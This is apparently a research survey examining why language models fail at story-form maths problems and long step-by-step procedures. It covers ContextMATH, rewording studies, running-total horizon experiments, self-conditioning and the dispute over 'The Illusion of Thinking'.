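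*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that emerge only during reinforcement learning. One responds to phrases that break a problem into parts, such as "Determine the angles". This feature could be the beginning of a planning skill or a habit of laying out solutions in a way the reward happened to favour.

Qin and colleagues also found that the limit on which new problems reinforcement learning can solve is not fixed. They built an artificial task in which a small model had to infer a sequence of actions and then carry it out. Reinforcement learning solved more new problems when they removed misleading cues from the data or reduced the number of possible actions. Using four times as much reinforcement-learning data also helped greatly, though the model still did not solve every problem. They caution that larger models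 with more extensive training may behave differently from the small ones they tested.

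## Which stage fails when the mathematics is hidden in a story?

Models solve fewer competition problems when researchers hide the mathematics in a story, and most of the extra failures seem to come from setup errors. There is weaker evidence that setup errors cause most failures on story problems overall. When asked to formulate story problems, GPT-5 set some up wrongly but often solved those anyway, and some apparent misreadings come from faults in the rewritten problems.

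### How ContextMATH hides the mathematics

Cao and colleagues published ContextMATH in January 2026. They rewrote the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 30 from 2025, and the MATH-500 problems at difficulty level 3 or above. The *Scenario Grounding* version of each problem puts the mathematics into a realistic story without making the reasoning harder. For the AIME problems, they also wrote a *Complexity Scaling* version, which replaces some of the stated conditions with small sub-problems. For example, the condition that there are 25 indicator lights becomes the condition that the lights form exactly 300 different pairs.

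One AIME problem from 2025 looks like this in its three versions:

- **Original:** Count the ordered triples of positive integers (*a*, *b*, *c*), none greater than 3⁶, for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 3⁷. Give the remainder when the count is divided by 1,000.
- **Scenario Grounding:** The three numbers are the outputs of components in an energy system. No output exceeds 729 units, and the sum of the cubes must be divisible by 2,187.
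- **Complexity Scaling:** Three drones each travel a whole number of steps, which must stay below a threshold that is a power of 3. A count of 250 is allowed and 2,000 is not. The sum of the cubes must be a multiple of another power of 3. A total of 1,458 fails and 8,748 passes.

In the last version, the solver has to work out that the threshold is 729, the only power of 3 between 250 and 2,000. The divisor must be 2,187, because 8,748 is 4 × 2,187 while 1,458 is only 2 × 729.

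OpenAI's o1-mini wrote, checked and revised the stories. Three experts with a background in competition mathematics then reviewed them independently. They judged whether each story was clear and plausible, wrote down the abstract problem it contained, and compared that with the original. They also gave the stories to Gemini and GPT-5 and looked for ambiguous wording whenever these models failed. This check slightly favours the two models, because the experts gave less scrutiny to flawed stories that the models solved.

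Some flaws remained in the stories. The drone problem uses "below" for a threshold of 729, which excludes 729 itself, but the original problem allows it. The answer to the story as written is 422, but the answer marked correct is 735, so a careful reader would be marked wrong.

Complexity Scaling also tests more than formulation, because its sub-problems add some calculation and o1-mini was instructed to include irrelevant details such as a drone's battery capacity. Qu and Gomes found that distractions that look relevant lower accuracy even on school problems.

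### How far accuracy falls

Cao and colleagues tested 46 open models, averaging 16 attempts per problem, and 15 proprietary models, with one attempt each. These are the scores of four of them, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024: original | Scenario Grounding | Complexity Scaling | AIME 2025: original | Scenario Grounding | Complexity Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.2 | 29.6 | 12.5 | 34.6 | 24.6 | 11.2 |
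| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 67.9 | 57.1 | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |

Each set has 30 problems, so GPT-5's smallest drop is two problems and its largest is seven. The small drop remained when Cao and colleagues produced two more sets of stories from the 2024 problems, and GPT-5 averaged 82.2% over the three sets.

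On average, the open and proprietary models both lost 13 points on Scenario Grounding. On Complexity Scaling, the open models lost 34 points and the proprietary models lost 20, but this gap is misleading. The open models' average for the original problems seems to include their high MATH-500 scores, even though MATH-500 has no Complexity Scaling version. On the AIME problems alone, the open models' full results give a drop of about 22 points, close to the proprietary models' 20.

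### What the error labels show

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on the AIME stories. They included only problems that the same model had solved in the original form. For each model, GPT-5 found formulation errors in about 80% of these cases, far more than errors of calculation or logic.

Selecting only problems that the model solved in their original form biases the result towards formulation errors, because it leaves out most problems whose mathematics was too hard for the model. Such a sample is reasonable for studying what goes wrong when a story is added, but it doesn't show which stage causes most failures on story problems.

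Qwen3-32B's scores on AIME 2025 show how much this could matter. It failed 30% of the original problems and 55% of the Complexity Scaling versions. Suppose it failed the story version of every problem it had failed in the original. The selection then leaves out 30 of every 55 story failures. If 80% of the other 25 are formulation errors, those 20 make up 36% of all 55 failures. The true share could be higher, since the model may also have misread some of the stories left out.

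GPT-5's labels also depend on the stories matching the original problems. One published example turns two rectangles into platforms on a building site. The first is 107 metres long and 16 wide, and the second is 184 metres long and 17 wide. A straight track runs along the right edge of the first platform and the front edge of the second. To match the original problem, "long" has to mean front to back on the first platform but side to side on the second. DeepSeek-R1 took it to mean front to back on both, so it placed the 17-metre side of the second platform on the track. GPT-5 labelled this an incorrect interpretation, although it was the more consistent reading of the story.

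In another story, the time a gear takes to complete one rotation "must not exceed six rotations per minute". DeepSeek-R1 failed to infer that a rotation takes at least 10 seconds, but the sentence confuses a time with a rate. A few examples can't show how common such faulty wording is, but where it occurs, it makes models look worse at formulating problems than they are.

### Is a correct formulation a prerequisite?

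Cao and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the formulations they gave on request, which o1-mini judged. Averaged over the five sets of stories, the results in percent were:

| Model | Formulation accuracy | Necessity (solved problems also formulated correctly) | Sufficiency (correctly formulated problems also solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.0 | 80.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.4 | 84.8 | 66.3 |
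| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 82.7 |

Qwen3-1.7B formulated most of the stories correctly but solved only about a third of those. GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on formulation accuracy and 48 points higher on sufficiency. By this measure, the smaller model was weaker at solving the problems than at formulating them.

Formulation also became less accurate as the underlying mathematics became harder. Qwen3-4B correctly formulated 84.8% of the Scenario Grounding stories from MATH-500, 74.2% of those from AIME 2024 and 51.7% of those from AIME 2025. Understanding a story therefore seems to depend partly on understanding its mathematics.

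Cao and colleagues conclude that a correct formulation is a prerequisite for solving a problem, because necessity is higher than formulation accuracy. This is the right comparison, since the two would be equal if a model's formulations had nothing to do with which problems it solved. But GPT-5's necessity was 85.6%, only about 4 points above its formulation accuracy of 81.4%. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, necessity was 77.2% and formulation accuracy was 77.1%, so there was practically no connection between formulating a problem correctly and solving it.

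A more direct test is to see how often GPT-5 solved a problem after o1-mini had judged its formulation wrong. Cao and colleagues do not report this share, but it can be calculated from their figures with Bayes' rule:

P(*R* | not *F*) = P(*R*) × (1 − P(*F* | *R*)) / (1 − P(*F*))

Here *R* means that the answer is right and *F* that the formulation is right. On the Complexity Scaling version of AIME 2025, GPT-5 solved 66.7% of the problems, formulated 66.7% correctly and had a necessity of 75.0%:

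0.667 × 0.25 / 0.333 = 0.50

GPT-5 solved 20 of the 30 problems, formulated 20 correctly and did both on 15, so it solved 5 of the 10 problems it formulated wrongly. The corresponding counts are 4 of 6 for the 2025 Scenario Grounding set, 5 of 7 for the 2024 Complexity Scaling set and 1 of 2 for the 2024 Scenario Grounding set. Across all four sets, GPT-5 solved 15 of the 25 problems it formulated wrongly (60%) and 78 of the 95 it formulated correctly (82%).

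AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have guessed the answers to many of those 15 problems. It probably had a workable setup while solving them. If o1-mini was wrong up to 10% of the time, as the human check suggests, it misjudged up to about 12 of GPT-5's 120 formulations, which could account for many of the 15. A model may well need a correct formulation to solve a problem, but asking for one separately can't prove this, because the model may not give the formulation it used.

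The same figures complicate the 80% result. GPT-5 failed 27 of the 120 AIME stories, but it had correctly formulated 17 of them when asked. Some of those 17 may be execution failures. In others, GPT-5 may have misread the story while solving it but not when asked to formulate it.

### Training on stories

Cao and colleagues next tried to improve models by training them on worked examples. They used Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and trained each on 50,000 plain problems, on story versions of those problems, or on both. All three kinds of training had the same number of steps. These are the results for the 14-billion model on AIME 2024, in percent:

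| Training | Original | Scenario Grounding | Complexity Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| Plain problems | 50.4 | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Stories | 58.3 | 46.4 | 38.8 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 |

Training on stories helped, but it also raised scores on the plain problems more than training on plain problems did, possibly because different models wrote the worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for the plain problems, while Qwen3-32B appears to have written those for the stories, so some of the benefit may come from solutions that were easier for a Qwen model to learn from. The best sign that stories teach something specific is that the gap between scores on original and Scenario Grounding problems was 4.0 points after mixed training, compared with 11.4 after training on plain problems alone.

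More practice at ordinary competition mathematics does not seem to close the gap. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen3-8B further on reasoning from DeepSeek's own model. This version scored slightly higher than the standard Qwen3-8B on the original AIME 2024 problems (75.0% against 73.8%) but lower on the Scenario Grounding versions (55.0% against 61.5%).

Cao and colleagues also tried dividing the work between two models. The first turned the story into a plain mathematical problem, and the second solved that problem without seeing the story. Average accuracy over the five sets, in percent, was:

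| Who formulates the problem | Qwen3-8B solves | Qwen3-14B solves |
|---|---|---|
| The solver, directly from the story | 53.9 | 57.7 |
| A separate Qwen3-14B, untuned | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| A separate Qwen3-14B, tuned to formulate | 22.3 | 24.6 |

The small loss with the untuned model is unsurprising. Qwen3-14B formulated 72% of the stories correctly when asked and solved about 80% of the corresponding original problems. Multiplying these rates gives 58%, close to the measured 56.2%. The second copy of the same model was no better at formulating the problems, and the solver could no longer return to the story to correct a mistake.

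The collapse after tuning is harder to explain. Cao and colleagues saw no sign of unstable training or overfitting, and they conclude that models can't easily learn to formulate from pairs of stories and plain problems alone. Each training example went straight from the story to the finished formulation, which may have taught the model to skip the reasoning that a formulation often requires. In the drone problem, for example, the model has to work out the threshold before writing it down.

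The experiment therefore shows that this way of training a formulation model failed. Correct formulations could still help, and so could a model that is better at producing them. GPT-5 solved 90% of the problems when given the original AIME wording, which is in effect a correct formulation.

### Why the school-level result can also be true

Cheng and colleagues found that execution was the weaker stage on GSM8K, which seems to contradict the ContextMATH results. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to ContextMATH's more complex stories. This is plausible because its Scenario Grounding problems average 133 words, its Complexity Scaling problems average 176, and the text often states the conditions indirectly. A GSM8K question usually states the numbers explicitly, in roughly the order the solver needs them.

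The two studies also differ in whether the models wrote out their working. Cheng and colleagues' main result comes from models that could not, whereas the strongest models in ContextMATH write long chains of thought. Yang and colleagues found that when models write out their working, reasoning errors outnumber calculation errors even on GSM8K's original questions, so the two studies' results do not conflict.

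### Does the wording itself cause failures?

A story problem might be hard because its sentences are complicated or unfamiliar, even if the mathematics isn't hidden. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tested this with five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the grammatical complexity of school problems, partly by how many content words separate a word from the one it depends on. For all five models, the GSM8K questions they failed tended to have higher scores than the ones they solved. Qwen's averages were 29.0 and 23.9. However, the score also includes the total number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, so longer questions score higher, and longer questions often need more steps.

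The researchers then had Llama 3 reword the failed questions to resemble ones the model had solved. In one question, Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far when she holds a gemstone. A dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet, and the model has to find how far beyond the reach of the flames Polly can stand and still hit the dragon while holding the gemstone. The model's first answer was 1,200, the length of the throw. After the rewording, it correctly subtracted the 1,000 feet and answered 200.

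When Williamson and colleagues reworded the GSM8K questions that the models had failed, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 59.7% and Qwen-7B's from 84.5% to 88.9%. Accuracy could not fall, because they reworded only failed questions. Any change of wording gives a model another chance at those questions, and if the solved questions had also been reworded, the models might have answered some of them incorrectly.

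In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed for the possibility that rewording a problem could lower accuracy as well as raise it. They rewrote problems in mathematics, logic and programming by spelling out intermediate goals, presenting the problem as a different kind of task, or removing surface detail. They then gave the original and rewritten versions to eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when GPT-4o chose a rewrite from the text alone, but choosing with a rule based on results from other problems raised accuracy by 11.0 points on the problems that were rewritten.

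Choosing the best wording of each problem after seeing the results raised accuracy by 27.6 points on average. This gain is an upper limit, because each model had several chances at each problem. But extra attempts at the original wording raised accuracy much less, so the wording itself mattered. Zhang and colleagues' results show that rewording can help a great deal on some problems but is harmful when applied routinely.

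Strong models seem to lose little accuracy when one story replaces another. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) rewrote 130 high-school competition problems with new stories and variable names but the same numbers and answers. Of 34 models, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenMath-Nemotron lost the most, 11.5 points. GPT-5 fell only from 97.7% to 96.9%. GPT-5's losses of 7 to 23 points on ContextMATH are therefore unlikely to come from unfamiliar wording alone. The indirect conditions probably matter more, although the AIME problems are also harder.

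### When the rewriting changes the problem

All these comparisons assume that rewriting a problem leaves its answer unchanged. This is difficult to guarantee, even in the examples researchers choose to publish. In one of Kirtane and colleagues' problems, two dog walkers with 16 and 12 dogs can transfer *x* dogs between them. In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives *y* signed copies to Alice. The official solution adds these to her first editions and gets *y* = 5. If the problem is read literally, she still has 16 first editions and the answer is 8.

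Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, measured how often automatically rewritten problems have wrong reference answers. For three earlier rewriting methods, some of which also change the numbers, the rate was 5% to 13% on GSM8K problems and 13% to 20% on MATH problems. A model that solves such a problem correctly is marked wrong, and this grading error looks like sensitivity to wording.

*RePro* avoids faulty answers by keeping only problems whose answers have a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step. Many small models still lost accuracy, so faulty answers can't explain the whole effect. Qwen2-1.5B, for example, lost 21.1 points on the easiest MATH problems. Some other models improved, often because the new version of a problem stated its conditions more clearly. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much the wording or numbers changed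 and how much accuracy fell, further evidence that unfamiliar wording is not the main difficulty.

### Models newer than GPT-5

GPT-5 is the newest model with published ContextMATH scores. Most tests of other recent models reword problems without hiding the conditions, and the losses are usually small. *Magenta* (2026) reports that the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon fell from 90.0% to 86.7% on paraphrased AIME 2026 problems, or one problem in 30. The 7-billion version fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. Both models solved every problem in both wordings when the *Magenta* system combined their reasoning with checks in Lean. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points on school problems with altered names and numbers when it used a chain of thought.

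Models are less consistent when they can't write out their reasoning. *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on the same algebra problems written as stories, as equations and as equations in words. The models had to reply with only the answer. Every model's accuracy varied with the form of the problem, though the average differences were modest.

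Questions about theorems show larger inconsistencies. In *FormInv* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86% of questions correctly but was inconsistent across supposedly equivalent versions of half the theorems. Here, too, some versions were not equivalent, and an audit of 15 paraphrases of one type found that 47% had the wrong meaning. The paper's opening example treats "√*x* > 0 for every real *x*" and "0 ≤ √*x*" as the same claim, but they differ when *x* is 0, so a model is right to accept only the second.

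The clearest evidence that newer models formulate problems inconsistently comes from translating theorems into Lean. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) used simple rules to reword the prose around the formulas, then compared the translations of the original and reworded theorems. For GPT-5.4 and three older OpenAI models, the two translations were provably equivalent in only 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the model and test set. These figures probably understate the models' understanding, because they count a pair as inconsistent if the code does not compile or if the automatic prover fails to match equivalent statements.

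## Can models carry out a long procedure when every step is given?

Language models make mistakes in long procedures even when they are given every step, but models that reason in writing complete many more steps than models that answer directly. GPT-5 could look up and add more than 2,000 numbers in one reply, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four numbers when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. These tests isolate execution well because the model doesn't have to set up the problem and has little or nothing to plan.

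### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result, it completes *H* steps with probability *p*ᴴ. To find the length at which this chance falls to some level *s*, set *p*ᴴ = *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call *H* the *horizon length* and usually set *s* to one half. For a model that is right 99% of the time, ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Other values are:

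| Accuracy per step | Steps before the chance of a perfect run falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When *p* is close to 1, *H* is roughly 0.693 / (1 − *p*), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy does this, but the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast.

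The formula assumes that *p* is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and their experiments show that *p* changes during a task.

### Keeping a running total

Their main task gives the model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one or more words and must report the total so far. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. If the next two words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it only has to look up values and add them.

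In the first experiment, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion received one word per turn and had to reply with only the total. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. At 99%, the chance would have taken 69 turns to fall to 50%.

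Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones that were equally good at the first step. The task requires no knowledge, so greater knowledge can't explain the difference. The researchers suspected that large models contain redundant circuits whose errors cancel out. They tried to imitate this by having Gemma3-12B answer several times and taking the majority answer, but this helped only a little.

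Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. The models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers when they had no total to maintain. When the models were given the numbers and had to add each one to their own previous total, accuracy slowly declined but stayed well above accuracy on the full task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is *state tracking*, or keeping and updating the right intermediate values.

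*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the same sizes of Qwen3 that had failed to keep the running total correct could keep a written counter correct when it went up by one each turn. Carrying a value forward is therefore not hard in itself. The models seem to start failing when they have to do it alongside a lookup and a two-digit addition.

A few of the recorded errors were in format rather than execution. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote "39 + 51 = 90" in the space for the answer, and the researchers marked this wrong because they had told models not to show their working. These errors affected only about a tenth of replies for most models.

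### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when all the earlier answers in the history were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a long list of wrong answers, the most likely continuation may be another wrong answer.

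Increasing model size solved the problem of length. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but inserting errors into that history still lowered their accuracy.

Reasoning models did not have this weakness. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results and may make it less likely to continue a pattern. The chat software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

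Other remedies worked less well:

- **Chain of thought.** Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps on request still self-conditioned. This test is less clean, because the researchers had to invent working to go with the inserted answers.
- **Checking.** Asking Gemma3 models to recheck the total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.
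- **Forgetting.** Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything older.

Self-conditioning may also affect agents, models that act over many steps in software or a simulated world. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent tests and judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and an agent can repeat a mistake for many other reasons. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from inserted histories with no outside environment. An agent's mistake can also change its environment, for example by damaging a file, and deleting the mistake from the record doesn't repair the file.

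### How far can a model get in one reply?

Sinha and colleagues next gave models many words at once and asked for a single total. They looked for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%.

| Model | Reasons in writing first? | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | Fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Over 100 |
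| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so the difference between them comes from the reasoning training and the written steps, not from size. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, these lengths would imply one mistake in about 540 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet and one in 9,800 for GPT-5. The true error rates could be higher, since a reasoning model can catch and correct some mistakes before it answers.

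Adding a list is also less strict than most procedures, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Even the largest models could not reliably multiply two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped substantially.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in the comparison, and models from late 2026 may well get further.

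### Longer procedures with varied arithmetic

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used procedures that mix operations and reuse earlier results. With inputs of 8 and 7, one of their short procedures runs as follows:

S1 = 8
S2 = 7
S3 = S1 + S2 = 15
S4 = S3 − S2 = 8
S5 = S4 − S2 = 1
S6 = S4 − S2 = 1
S7 = S2 + S5 = 8

The model receives the instructions without the values and must return S7. Panda and colleagues generated 55,000 such problems with 5 to 95 steps and gave them to 15 openly available models, ranging in size from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion (Kimi-K2.5). They did not test commercial models such as GPT-5. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

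The researchers also checked each step for ten models that usually showed their working. They counted a step as correct if it followed from the model's own previous values, so an early mistake did not make every later step wrong. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

A constant error rate would produce nearly the same fall, so the fall does not by itself show that the models make more errors per step in long procedures. A model that makes a mistake on 4% of steps completes on average 89% of a 5-step procedure before its first error, but only 25% of a 95-step procedure. The models tested completed on average about 4 steps before the first error in the short procedures and about 27 in the long ones. These averages combine very different models, however, so they could hide a rising error rate in some of them.

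The first error was most often an *arithmetic slip*, where the model used the right values and operation but got the wrong result. Many slips were small. When the researchers raised the difference allowed at each step from 0.1% to 1%, the share of steps that Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, completed before its first error rose from 52% to 85%. The model had often rounded too roughly, which still makes the final answer wrong when it must be correct to three decimal places.

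*State-tracking errors*, in which the model uses the wrong earlier value, swaps two values or skips a step, became more common as procedures grew longer. They made up 22.5% of first errors in 5-step procedures and 36.3% in 95-step ones. Procedures were also harder when steps could draw on the last seven results instead of only the latest one. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 46% to 38%.

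*Missing answers* account for much of the fall in accuracy. They made up 28.8% of wrong answers at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95. Given the overall accuracy, about 11% of replies to the short procedures contained no readable answer, compared with about 34% of replies to the long ones. This increase of about 24 points is more than half of the 43-point fall in accuracy. Output format and reply length can explain at most this much of the fall, because many models that gave no answer had probably already made a mistake. Among replies that contained an answer, accuracy still fell from about 71% to 31%.

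The prompt may have caused some of these failures, because it included instructions both to show every step and to output only the final answer. gpt-oss-120b often answered immediately and showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its replies. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-5.2 when its reasoning was switched off. The model did not always count the ones in a list one at a time when told to, and it sometimes refused to write out the count. The paper suggests that this happened because OpenAI trained or prompted the model not to disclose its internal reasoning. A model that skips a step in this way may still be able to carry it out.

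Large numbers made some procedures harder. Repeated multiplication produced results as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and accuracy was 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. But large numbers don't explain the whole decline in accuracy on longer procedures. When every value stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from 59.6% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% on those of 85 or 95.

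Some strong models rarely failed on the easier procedures. DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of 2,000 procedures that started from numbers between 0 and 1, used addition alone or mixed operations, and did not rely on results from much earlier steps. Its accuracy over the whole test was 56.6%. For a model like this, the kind of arithmetic seems to matter more than the number of steps.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

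Before these two studies, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument about what models' performance on long procedures shows. The paper tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take at least 255 and 10 take at least 1,023.

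Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm into the prompt for two of the puzzles. The models still failed at about the same size, which the researchers took as evidence that the models are poor at following logical steps.

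The supplied algorithms do not completely isolate execution. The one for the Tower of Hanoi is recursive: to move 8 disks, move 7 out of the way, move the largest, then move the 7 back on top. To turn this into a list of moves, a model has to keep track of many nested instructions. The algorithm for the other puzzle, Checker Jumping, is only a search method. The model has to try possible moves and back out of dead ends, so it still has to find the solution. Models' failure to benefit from this algorithm is therefore weak evidence about whether they can follow prescribed steps.

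Models may also have known the Hanoi algorithm already, in which case supplying it gave them no new information. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models evidently knew the method, but they did not have to carry out the 32,767 moves themselves.

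Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen conceded that most models failed before 9 disks, well within the limit, and suggested that they had cut long answers short before reaching it, as some of the replies stated.

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made wrong moves long before length became a problem. With 8 disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early would make the list incomplete but wouldn't produce an illegal move, so their evidence is stronger on this point. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 still failed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words.

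Lawsen was right to object to a third puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet the original paper counted those cases as failures. The revised version drops them and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

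*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated parts of the study with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each puzzle ten times. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model succeeded even with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, a version that takes up to 200 moves. The hardest version had five pairs and a three-person boat, and it has very few valid solutions. Difficulty in River Crossing depended on how hard it was to find a solution, not on the number of moves.

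Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no reply had to be long. Gemini still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more, which is further evidence against output limits as the explanation. But this doesn't show that Gemini failed at execution, because the prompts apparently did not include the algorithm and Gemini had to work out how to continue from the middle of a puzzle.

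Sinha and colleagues interpret the original results as failures of execution. In their view, a model that makes dozens of correct moves must know the plan, and eventually makes a mistake carrying it out. Some details don't fit a simple version of this account, in which every move carries the same risk of error. In that case, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first mistake occurs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks, while it failed before move 50 with 12.

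*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a later system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. For each move, the system samples several replies from the model, discards any that show signs of trouble, and continues until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. By the horizon formula, even a 50% chance of completing that many moves requires an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per move. Voting can achieve this rate if the model is usually right and its wrong answers rarely agree.

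### Why accuracy can seem to collapse

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes sudden falls in accuracy to small errors that build up, rather than to the model losing the method. When a model picks out the relevant parts of a text, its attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. In a repetitive task, these small errors can all be in the same direction. The model keeps choosing the right token until the total error passes a threshold.

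They describe the total error by *q* random numbers, one for each plausible way of going wrong. The numbers follow a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*. The accuracy *a* is the chance that the combined error stays below the threshold:

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here *r* measures how noisy the model is, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. With *q* = 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). The following table compares this case with the constant, independent errors of the horizon formula, with *r* and *p* chosen so that both give 50% accuracy at 100 steps:

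| Steps | Constant, independent errors | Accumulating errors (*q* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

With accumulating errors, the model looks flawless on short tasks and then fails abruptly, although its method never changes.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including list reversal, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning switched on. The formula fitted most of the results well, whereas the assumption that errors are constant and independent fitted poorly.

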